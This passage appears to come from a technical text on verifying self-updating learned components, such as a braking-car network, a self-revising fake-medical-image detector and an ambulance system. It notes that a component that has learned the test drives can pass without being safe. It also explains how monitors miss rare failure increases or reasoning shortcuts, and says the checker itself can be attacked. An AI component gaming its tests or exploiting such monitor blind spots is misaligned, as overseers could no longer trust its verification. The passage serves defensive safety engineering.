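Sculley and colleagues recommend a form of freezing for signals that other models use. The consuming model runs on a fixed copy of the old version until its engineers have examined the new one. The copy gradually goes out of date, and the team has to maintain several versions of the same signal. A frozen network for a car's camera still computes the same function, but its measured failure rate may rise as vehicles and road signs appear that were not in its training data.

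Re-verification becomes less reliable when a component generates many candidate updates. A version of the braking car that fails slightly more than once in a thousand drives passes the earlier test of 6,900 clean drives about once in a thousand attempts. If a component generates 1,000 such versions and each faces a fresh test, the probability that at least one passes is about 63%. Reducing this to 0.1% requires a test that each bad version passes only once in a million attempts, or about 13,800 clean drives per version, only twice as many. The drives must be new each time, because a component that has learned from the test drives can pass them without being safe elsewhere.

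Checking updates separately can also miss their combined effect. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself in use. In one configuration, the detector accepted seven changes in a single batch, each safe by itself. Together they reversed the balance of its errors, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds of revision did not fix this. The checker therefore has to test the whole batch together. *MedForge-RSI* also recommends that the checker be simple enough to audit and subject to outside checks, because it is also a target for attack.

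A monitor that enforces a limit, such as the Simplex switch, works without information about how the learned component has changed. A monitor that detects rising failure rates is much less effective when failures are rare. If the rate doubles from one to two in a thousand, 1,000 drives produce one extra failure on average, which could easily be chance. After 10,000 drives the change is fairly clear, but by then the car has had about ten more failures than its guarantee allowed.

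Neither kind of monitor can detect a reasoning shortcut if it reads the same symbols as the rules. A monitor that checks whether the ambulance stops for every "pedestrian" would report no violations, because the network in the example never outputs that word.
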